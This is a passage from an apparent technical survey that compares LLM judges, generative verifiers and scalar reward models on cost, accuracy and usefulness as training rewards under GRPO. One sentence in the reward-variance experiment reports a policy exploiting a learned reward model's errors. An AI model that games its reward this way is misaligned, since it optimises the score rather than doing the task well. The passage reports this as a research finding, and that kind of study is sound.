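When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for checking solutions, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as self-consistency to match it on MATH, a set of competition problems. It needed 128 times as much to gain 3.8 per cent. The test had 128 problems, so that gain is at most five problems. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the verifier nearly doubled the accuracy of self-consistency but used 256 times the compute. Training the verifier was still worthwhile, since a model that was only prompted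 to check solutions needed up to 16 times as much compute to match the trained verifier's accuracy.

Montgomery and colleagues added a scalar model to this comparison. Picking the solution it scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8 per cent accuracy on AIME 2025, against 66.6 for voting (self-consistency), because a wrong solution sometimes received a very high score. Combining the scores with the vote worked better. One method adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. If three solutions with the answer 70 score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and one with the answer 64 scores 0.9, then 70 wins by 1.6 to 0.9. This method reached 68.8 per cent, and a variant that averages the scores and penalises rare answers reached 69.1.

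The next table shows how far the combined methods led Heimdall, which also took the vote into account, at equal total budgets.

| Budget per problem | Lead of scalar scores plus voting |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 6.1 points |
| 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 2.5 points |
| 13.8 minutes | 15.3 points |
| 15.7 minutes | 2.8 points |

Heimdall beat the combined methods above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes, when it checked each solution twice, its most efficient setting. With only one check per solution, it never overtook them at up to 128 solutions.

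In about 24 minutes, the processor could generate and score 32 solutions with the scalar model, or generate 8 and check each twice with Heimdall. In 13.8 minutes, Heimdall had time to check only one or two solutions, which accounts for the scalar model's 15-point lead. With more time, extra solutions rarely change the winning answer, and better checking helps more than generating more solutions.

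These results support using scalar scores alongside voting on problems with a short final answer. Voting is not possible for essays or chat replies, because no two are the same. The scalar model would have to be used alone on such tasks, and it did worse than a simple vote when used that way in these results.

### Counting calls for a response group

In training, the evaluator scores a response group, the G responses that the policy samples for one prompt. A scalar model needs one call per response. A pairwise judge needs one call for each of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs, or twice that if it judges each pair in both orders. It can also compare each response with n fixed reference responses instead, which takes Gn calls. The last column uses the token counts from the worked example above.

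| Method | Calls | G = 8 | G = 16 | Tokens for G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | G | 8 | 16 | 4,800 |
| All pairs, one order | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 61,600 |
| All pairs, both orders | G(G − 1) | 56 | 240 | 123,200 |
| Against n = 8 references | Gn | 64 | 128 | 140,800 |

For a single pair, the verifier processed 1.8 times as many tokens as the scalar model. For a group of eight responses, comparing all pairs in one order takes 12.8 times as many, because each response appears in seven comparisons. A verifier that rated each response alone, and still wrote 1,000 tokens each time, would process 14,400 tokens, three times as many as the scalar model. Most of the extra tokens therefore come from the pairwise format.

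For a group of eight responses, fixed references require the most calls, but that number grows in proportion to the group size G, while the number of pairs grows with G². Using eight references takes fewer calls than judging every pair in both orders once G exceeds nine, and fewer than judging every pair in one order once G exceeds 17. A single reference needs only G calls, but every reward then depends on how good that reference is.

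Best-of-n selection takes less compute because it only has to identify the best response. A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven comparisons. Training requires a reward for every response at every step, which is one reason pairwise judges slow it down.

### Ensembles of small judges

Lail and Markham tested whether several ratings from a cheap judge could replace one from an expensive judge. They used RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain, which left 1,753 prompts with four responses each. The judge rated every response from 1 to 10, either once or eight times, and the response with the highest average won. In some runs, the instructions included a one-sentence criterion for the domain. For mathematics, the criterion was to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. One unit of cost is the price of a single round of ratings by GPT-5.4.

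| Judge | Ratings per response | Criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
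| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Eight ratings from GPT-5.4 cost an estimated five times as much as one, because the estimate includes the input cost once and the output cost eight times. The first three ratings produced most of the benefit.

Part of the gain from averaging eight ratings depends on the scoring rule. Lail and Markham count every tie as an error, and averaging cut GPT-5.4's tie rate from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, giving half credit for ties would have shrunk the gain from 9.8 points to about 2. Some ties probably did not involve the correct response, so the gain under half credit would lie between those two figures.

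Domain criteria add almost nothing to inference cost, but the organisers have to know each prompt's domain to choose the right criterion, and the criterion reveals to the judge what the benchmark is testing. Someone who judges unsorted user requests would first need a way to classify them. A leaderboard can include judges that had domain criteria, but it should list them separately from judges that had only general instructions.

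### Reasoning only when uncertain

Many pairs are easy enough to judge without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained CAMEL, a 14-billion-parameter judge, to name a winner first and then reconsider if necessary. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens,

$$c = \big|\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})\big|.$$

If c is at least 5, the model keeps its first verdict. Otherwise, it writes out its reasoning and gives a second verdict. A gap of 5 corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1, so the model skips the reasoning only when it gives its first verdict a probability above 99.3 per cent.

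| CAMEL setting | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reasons when uncertain | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reasons | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Selective reasoning kept about 70 per cent of the average gain. Reasoning added only 2.3 points on RewardBench but 9.4 on RM-Bench, so the extra tokens improve a verifier's score only slightly on a benchmark of easy pairs.

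The model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes five short answers in parallel and reasons at length only if fewer than four of them agree. On MATH, 58 per cent of problems needed no long reasoning. Compared with a version that always reasoned at length, it cut latency from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and compute from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion FLOPs, while accuracy rose from 75.2 to 78.4 per cent. The paper's text reports savings of 62 per cent in latency and 49 per cent in compute, but its table supports only 35 and 33 per cent.

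A third approach shortens the reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. It takes about one-ninth as many steps as a judge of the same size that writes out its reasoning, but with efficient serving software it runs only 6 to 7 times faster, because both judges take the same time to read the input.

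Judging can also be split between two models. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast pairwise reward model, which outputs a number without generating text, and used it to estimate how unfamiliar each pair of responses was. They sent the most unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RM-Bench accuracy | Time |
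|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| 44.1%, chosen at random | 77.1% | 2,615 seconds |
| 44.1%, most uncertain | 81.9% | 3,007 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

With the same number of calls to DeepSeek-R1, choosing uncertain pairs was 4.8 points better than choosing pairs at random. But the uncertain pairs were harder and took longer to judge. By interpolation, random choice would have reached about 78.5 per cent in the same 3,007 seconds, so the advantage at equal time is closer to 3.4 points. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of cost when some calls take much longer than others.

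Sending hard cases to a stronger judge improves accuracy only if that judge gets them right. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two classifier-like models, which output probabilities without writing text, with three inexpensive language model judges on 5,003 judgments. The language model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Combining a classifier with one of these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. DeepSeek-R1 helped far more in the previous experiment because it was 20 points more accurate than the model it supported.

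### Plotting accuracy against cost

A plot with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical shows which evaluators are worth their price. The following procedure works for a mixed leaderboard:

1. Choose one unit and measure every evaluator in it, including repeated calls, both presentation orders and failed verdicts.
2. Use a logarithmic cost axis, since costs can differ by a factor of a thousand.
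3. Plot each configuration as a separate point with its margin of error. For a judge with an adjustable confidence threshold, such as CAMEL, draw a curve.
4. Mark the *Pareto frontier*, the points for which no other configuration is both at least as cheap and at least as accurate, and better on one of the two.

In Lail and Markham's results, the cost-accuracy frontier runs from GPT-5.4 nano with eight ratings, through GPT-5.4 with one rating (first without a criterion, then with one), to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each with eight ratings and a criterion. GPT-5.4 with eight ratings falls below the frontier with or without a criterion, because Haiku was more accurate at about a quarter of the cost. A single GPT-5.4 rating is on the frontier because it scored 0.3 points more than the eight nano ratings, at 2.5 times the price, but that difference is smaller than the margin of error of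 about 2 points on each score.

Scalar models seldom have a price per token, so the organisers have to derive one from processor time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour for an H100, the scalar model of Montgomery and colleagues would cost about 4 cents per 1,000 solutions, and two checks by Heimdall about $89. These figures assume the processor is always busy. If it is idle half the time, the cost per judgment doubles, whereas a commercial provider charges only for the tokens it processes. The survey of reward models recommends publishing latency, generated tokens, throughput and memory use alongside accuracy, which would let readers redo the calculation for their own hardware.

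### Equal cost or equal size

Comparing models of equal size is the right way to find out whether reasoning improves a judge, because it holds the underlying network roughly constant. It also suits cases where memory is the limit, such as when the evaluator shares a processor with the policy. But it favours the verifier in most practical decisions. In the worked example, the 8-billion-parameter verifier used as much compute per pair as a scalar model with 14.7 billion parameters. A fair comparison on compute would therefore use a scalar model of about that size, and a fair comparison on price or latency would use an even larger one.

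The budget should also include every cost that depends on the choice of evaluator. When the responses already exist, as in grading a finished model, only the cost of judging counts. In best-of-n selection, money saved on judging can pay for more candidates, so the comparison should include the cost of generating them. For a few hundred high-stakes judgments, even the verifier in the worked example would cost only a few dollars, so the choice should be based on accuracy.

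## What training needs from a reward that accuracy does not measure

An evaluator that chooses between two finished responses only has to rank them correctly. Training also uses the gaps between scores and compares several responses to the same prompt, so two evaluators with the same pairwise accuracy can train a policy at very different speeds or push it in different directions.

### How GRPO uses a reward

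Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models with rewards. The policy samples a response group for a prompt, and the evaluator gives each of the G responses a reward R_i. GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for each response, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

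Here μ is the mean of the group's G rewards, and σ is their standard deviation, the square root of their average squared distance from μ. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The algorithm makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, so a reward matters only relative to the others in its group.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a group of eight responses in which six receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The judges check each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. With five criteria of equal weight, six responses could each earn 0.8 by meeting four, even if they miss different ones. These six responses form 15 tied pairs out of the group's 28 pairs. The group's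 mean reward is 0.675 and its standard deviation is 0.263.

| Responses | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.47 |
| One | 0.6 | −0.075 | −0.28 |
| One | 0 | −0.675 | −2.56 |

The response with a reward of 0 dominates this update. If it had also earned 0.8, the advantage of the 0.6 response would have been −2.65 instead of −0.28, although its own reward would not have changed. The six tied responses all get the same push, so the policy cannot learn which of them is best. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G when they calculate σ, which makes all three advantages about 6 per cent smaller.)

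### Groups with equal rewards

If all eight responses receive the same reward, whether 0.8 or 0, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward then provides no training signal for that prompt. Programs usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.

Such groups are common when the reward is simply right or wrong. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance of a uniform group is

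$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

The chance that a group of eight is uniform is under 1 per cent when p is 0.5 but 66 per cent when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be uniform. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more, which keeps the batch full but wastes the computation used to generate the discarded responses.

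A judge can reduce the problem by giving finer scores. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. But when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings matched labels from three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings. Finer scores can therefore come with lower accuracy.

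### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers call a reward *dense* in two senses. In the first, the evaluator gives graded scores that distinguish every response in a group, such as 2.31, 2.28 and 1.90 instead of 1, 1 and 0. In the second, it gives feedback on each step or token instead of only at the end of the response. A scalar reward model is usually dense only in the first sense, since it returns one finely graded number for a whole response.

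| Evaluator | Graded score for each response | Feedback on each step |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Yes | Only with training on labelled steps |
| DPO policy | Yes | Yes, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens |
| Prompted judge | Coarse, unless a program reads the probabilities | If the instructions ask for it |
| Pairwise reasoning verifier | Only after conversion | Its text may identify a faulty step, but not as a number |

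*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tests how well general reasoning models find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Changing a few words in the instructions moved their scores by up to 3 or 4 points, and some judgments ran out of tokens or fell into loops. These failures are a reason to train a verifier for this task instead of only prompting a general model.

Step rewards also change what GRPO compares. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an implementation for agents that calculates μ and σ over the rewards for every step of every attempt. Four attempts of about 50 steps each give a pool of about 200 rewards. In a pool of n numbers, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the largest possible advantage is 1.7 for four whole attempts but 14 for 200 steps. The paper reports values between 5 and 9. One unusual step can therefore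 get far more weight than a whole attempt could.

The rest of this section concerns the first sense of density, which is the one that separates scalar models from most generative judges.

### Why low reward variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examine how far an evaluator spreads its scores over the responses that the policy actually produces. For a prompt x, the reward variance is

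$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy π samples independently. It is half the average squared gap between two scores. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so it places no limit on reward variance.

Suppose a policy in training gives equal probability to four responses, A to D, ordered from best to worst. One reward model ranks all four correctly but gives them almost the same score. Another gives A a high score but ranks the other three in reverse.

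| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 100% |
| Lopsided | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

Plain policy-gradient training does not divide by the standard deviation, so the upward pull on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For A, this is 0.25 × 0.0015 = 0.0004 with the flat model and 0.25 × 0.7425 = 0.186 with the lopsided one. The lopsided model is less accurate, but it moves the policy towards the best response about 500 times as fast.

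Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The time until the policy's expected reward rises by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3},$$

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the evaluator's own.

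A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one from which it learns quickly. The inaccurate model ranks at most 2/N of the pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible responses. The lopsided model above follows the same design. It correctly ranks only the pairs that include A, which is half of the pairs for four responses and would be 0.2 per cent for 1,000. The policy learns well from it only because the model's one strong preference is correct. If the model had given the score of 1.00 to D, the policy would have learned the worst response just as quickly, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models. The theorem also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately and that the algorithm knows the exact gradient.

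Reward variance also depends on the policy. An evaluator that separates excellent essays from good ones may give a weak policy's essays nearly equal scores because they are all poor. Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two reward models can differ between starting policies, so a single ranking cannot be right for all of them. But a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring response however small its lead.

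### The experiment with a perfectly accurate reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could calculate. They used the scores of ArmoRM, the scalar model that once led RewardBench, and relabelled the UltraFeedback preference dataset to match. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from UltraFeedback and from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

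A sixth reward was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It was the true reward, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. The order of the responses to each prompt stayed the same, but the differences in reward between responses almost disappeared on those prompts.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
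|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first divided each reward by its standard deviation over all prompts and responses to put the rewards on a common scale. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that reward's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test of best-of-four selection, the same share for GPT-5's ratings was 26 per cent, close to the true reward's figure in the table.

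Measured by the true reward, the policy trained with the flattened reward improved significantly more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward, but that advantage did not last. With longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the model's errors.

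Across the six rewards other than the unmodified true reward, improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six is a small sample, and it includes an artificial reward with perfect accuracy and very low variance, which helps make the accuracy correlation negative. The other versions of the experiment support a weaker conclusion.

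| Version | Correlation with reward variance | With accuracy on the policy's responses | With variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| The same as the second row, but first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

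Variance alone predicts the improvement well only in the first version. In the next two, variance and accuracy together predict it much better than either does alone. In the last version, the learned models had similar variances, so variance could explain little.

### What changes when GRPO rescales the rewards

Razin and colleagues ran these experiments with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by σ. GRPO does divide by σ, which removes much of the disadvantage of a flat reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that multiplying all rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. The flat model's scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would. The lopsided model gives A, the best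 response, an advantage of 1.73. That is only 1.3 times the flat model's advantage for A, compared with 500 times without the division.

The factor of 0.001 in the experiment would cancel in the same way, so GRPO would calculate almost the same advantages from the flattened reward as from the true one. The main experimental result may therefore not carry over to GRPO. The researchers did not repeat that experiment with GRPO, but they did repeat a comparison of four public scalar models with it. The table gives the results for a policy with 1 billion parameters.

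| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | True reward gained with RLOO | Gained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance improved the policy most under both algorithms. With two other policies, the gains under GRPO were similar, and the reward model with the highest variance never produced the largest gain.

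Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference when a group has two responses. The better-scored response gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whatever the gap. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt, apparently with both algorithms. If so, the size of the gaps had no effect under GRPO. The policy still learned about twice as much from one of the two reward models with 70.0 per cent accuracy as from the other. The pattern of the models' errors is a likely reason. Errors that consistently favour one feature, such as length, push the policy in one direction, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

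Rescaling has a cost, because it enlarges meaningless differences along with real ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise, r_i = f_i + ε_i. If the true values in a group have variance V and the noise has variance τ², the share of the advantages' variance that comes from noise is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{V+\tau^2}.$$

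Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group of responses whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1 per cent of the variance. In a group of nearly equal responses, whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.05, it accounts for 80 per cent. GRPO gives both groups the same total weight because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Without that division, the second group's advantages would have about one-eightieth of the variance of the first group's, so its noise would do little harm.

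Noise here means any difference between a response's score and its true quality. A scalar model that gives a response the same score every time can still be noisy in this sense, and running it twice would not reveal the problem.

Coarse scores have a related weakness. If seven responses get a 7 and one gets an 8, GRPO calculates the same advantages as it would for seven wrong answers and one correct one. A one-point difference, which may come from rounding, therefore affects training as much as the difference between a wrong answer and a correct one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to reward variance, so with the same amount of noise, reducing the variance to one-hundredth makes this minimum 100 times as large.

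The paper on diversity and quality tested the effect with a scalar reward model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. Removing the division raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, which fits the explanation that it enlarges noise, since those rewards contain none.

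*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) supports keeping the division, which it interprets as an adaptive step size that lets the algorithm take larger steps on prompts where the plain gradient is small. Its analysis assumes a single correct answer to each question, so it does not cover noisy scores for chat responses. *MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee a larger expected improvement under GRPO. That does not contradict the cancellation, because the improvement is measured in the reward's own units and shrinks tenfold if all the scores do. The claim is informative for right-or-wrong rewards, where the units are fixed and a group split evenly between right and wrong answers has the highest variance and gives the clearest contrast.

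A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each group's weight is then proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance. Scaling all of an evaluator's scores still has no effect, but groups of nearly equal responses no longer get as much weight as groups with large differences. The flattened reward would again work poorly for training under this rule, because its gaps shrink on only half of the prompts.

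### Four ways to turn a verdict into a reward

A scalar model's output can serve directly as a reward. A pairwise judge chooses between two responses, so developers have to convert its choice into a number for each response. Training policies with different conversions has produced clearly different results, and the designs of the conversions suggest some of the reasons.

One method uses the probability that the response beats a reference response. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, ask the judge about both presentation orders and average the answers:

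$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(y \text{ wins} \mid y \text{ first}) + P(y \text{ wins} \mid y_{\text{ref}} \text{ first})\big].$$

A response identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, so position bias cancels in that case. But the reward flattens out for responses far better or far worse than the reference. If three responses beat the reference by 2, 4 and 6 in log-odds, their rewards are 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998. The two gaps in quality are equal, but the second gap in reward is less than a sixth of the first.

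Xu, Zuo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the policy has little to gain from pushing further on prompts where it already beats the reference easily. They train with PPO, whereas GRPO's division by σ would spread a group of closely spaced probabilities back out to the usual range and remove most of this protection.

Another method needs no reference and uses the judge's expected rating as the reward, which is the sum of each rating k times its probability p_k. But the judge never compares the responses, and much of the variation in its ratings may be between prompts, which GRPO cannot use. The probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response is correct can also serve as a reward. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that recording only the sampled "yes" or "no" produces many ties and loses most of the ranking information in that probability.

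The third method compares the responses in a group with one another. The reward is each response's win rate,

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the judge prefers y_i to y_j and 0 otherwise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use a version that multiplies the number of wins by a constant, which makes no difference under GRPO.

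Each comparison has one winner, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5, however much the policy improves, and developers need another measure to monitor progress. A consistent ranking of eight responses also always produces the same advantages, from 1.53 for the best to −1.53 for the worst, even if all eight are equally good. If the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, three responses can form a preference cycle in which each wins once, and a group of just those three gets no training signal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce such cycles by asking the judge several times and dropping the preferences with the weakest support.

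The last method compares every response with the same n fixed references a_1 to a_n and counts the wins:

$$r(y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ a_k\,].$$

When responses are compared with references, the average reward can rise as the policy improves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues generate the references with a separate, unchanging model so that the standard does not shift during training. But with n references the reward has only n + 1 possible values, so ties are common, and the policy can become much better than the references. With eight references and eight responses per group, if the policy wins each comparison 99 per cent of the time and the results are independent, every response gets a perfect score in 53 per cent of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. Developers would then have to replace the references with better ones.

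The next table shows the GRPO advantages that each of the four methods gives to an invented group of four responses. The responses' true qualities, in log-odds, are 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 and 0. The single reference has a quality of 0.5, and the four fixed references have qualities of 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The judge's expected ratings for the responses are 8.1, 8.0, 6.6 and 5.9, and it always chooses the better response in a direct comparison.

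| Reward | Quality 3.0 | Quality 2.8 | Quality 1.0 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.04 | 0.88 | −0.56 | −1.36 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 0.96 | 0.89 | −0.38 | −1.47 |
| Expected rating | 1.02 | 0.91 | −0.59 | −1.34 |
| Win rate within the group | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Wins against four references | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.70 | −1.26 |

The two best responses are almost equally good, but the win rate separates them as widely as it separates the second from the third, because a win counts the same whether the margin is 0.2 or 1.8. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that differences in the number of wins reflect differences in quality, but within a group these differences reflect only how many responses lie in between. Comparing responses with fixed references can reflect quality somewhat better if the references are evenly spread in quality, because a larger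 gap then contains more of them. In the example, no reference lies between the two best responses, so they tie.

### Why verdict probabilities crowd towards 0 or 1

The two probability-based methods work worse when the judge reasons before its verdict, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict token. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes that token as a transcription of a decision already made in the text.

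The judge may still be uncertain, but the uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it writes. If z stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of verdict A is

$$P(A) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(A\mid z).$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the judge's possible lines of reasoning favour A and 30 per cent favour B, and each leads to its verdict with probability 0.99. The overall probability of A is about 0.70, but a program that reads the probability of A at the verdict token after one line of reasoning gets either 0.99 or 0.01. In the example of four responses, with probabilities this extreme, comparing each response with one reference would give rewards of about 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three responses that beat the reference would each get an advantage of 0.58, despite a large difference in quality between the second and the third.

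Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing on RewardBench. When GPT-4o rated responses on a nine-point scale, its probability distribution over ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.5. When GPT-4o named the better of two responses, reasoning reduced it from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving almost no uncertainty in the verdict token.

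Developers can skip the reasoning, which preserves the spread but loses the benefit of reasoning on hard pairs. They can also sample several pieces of reasoning and average the verdicts, which estimates the overall probability directly. Eight samples give nine possible values and require generating about eight times as much text. Counting wins avoids the problem by using only the choice, not its probability.

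### Whether good ordering is enough

Some researchers reply that the size of the gaps hardly matters if the order is right. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that GRPO depends on ranking the responses within a group correctly, and that any pair in the wrong order misleads the policy. *GOPO* (2026) goes further and discards the scores altogether. It ranks the G responses and sets

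$$A_i = 2 - \big(\rho(i)-1\big)\,\frac{4}{G-1},$$

where ρ(i) is the rank of response i. The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal distances between them. The paper claims that this improves on GRPO's usual advantages for tasks without automatically checkable answers.

Scalar reward models learn from labels that record which response is better but not by how much, so there is good reason to distrust the gaps between their scores. A single extreme score can also distort the advantages of a whole group. In the group at the start of this section, the response with a reward of 0 left the 0.6 response with an advantage of only −0.28. If the six tied responses share the average of their ranks' values, the rank formula gives them 0.57 each, the 0.6 response −1.43 and the last one −2.

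In the same example, the 0.6 response falls just one criterion short of the leaders, but ranking penalizes it almost as much as a response that met none. If a program broke the six-way tie arbitrarily, equally scored responses would get advantages ranging from 2 to −0.86. Ranking also amplifies noise among nearly equal responses at least as readily as GRPO's division does, because it always spreads the group over the full range. Using only the order is therefore most useful when the responses differ clearly or the evaluator can reliably detect small differences.

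Even if training only needs a reward model to rank responses correctly, the model has to do so for the policy's own responses, which leaderboards do not test. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, one of them without any of the policy's responses. That model had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback's responses, 76.2 per cent, and would have ranked first on a leaderboard built from them. On the responses it had to score when used to train the policy, it ranked 58.7 per cent of pairs correctly, the lowest of the five.

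## Experiments that train policies with judges and scalar models

The direct way to find out which evaluator makes the best reward is to train policies with several of them and compare the results. Such experiments are expensive, and few of them include both judges and scalar models.

### One set of preferences, two kinds of reward

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative model from each of two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using the same 40,500 human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the smaller generative model ranked responses much more accurately than the scalar model of the same size. Wang, Gan and colleagues had found a similar gap on RewardBench, where their generative model scored 80.0 per cent and their scalar model 74.1.

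Wang, Zhu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, using each evaluator in turn. They used the scalar model's score directly as the reward. With the generative model, they tried two rewards, the probability that a response beats a reference response and the number of wins against other responses in the group. The table shows results for policies that reasoned before answering, but the evaluators saw only the final answers.

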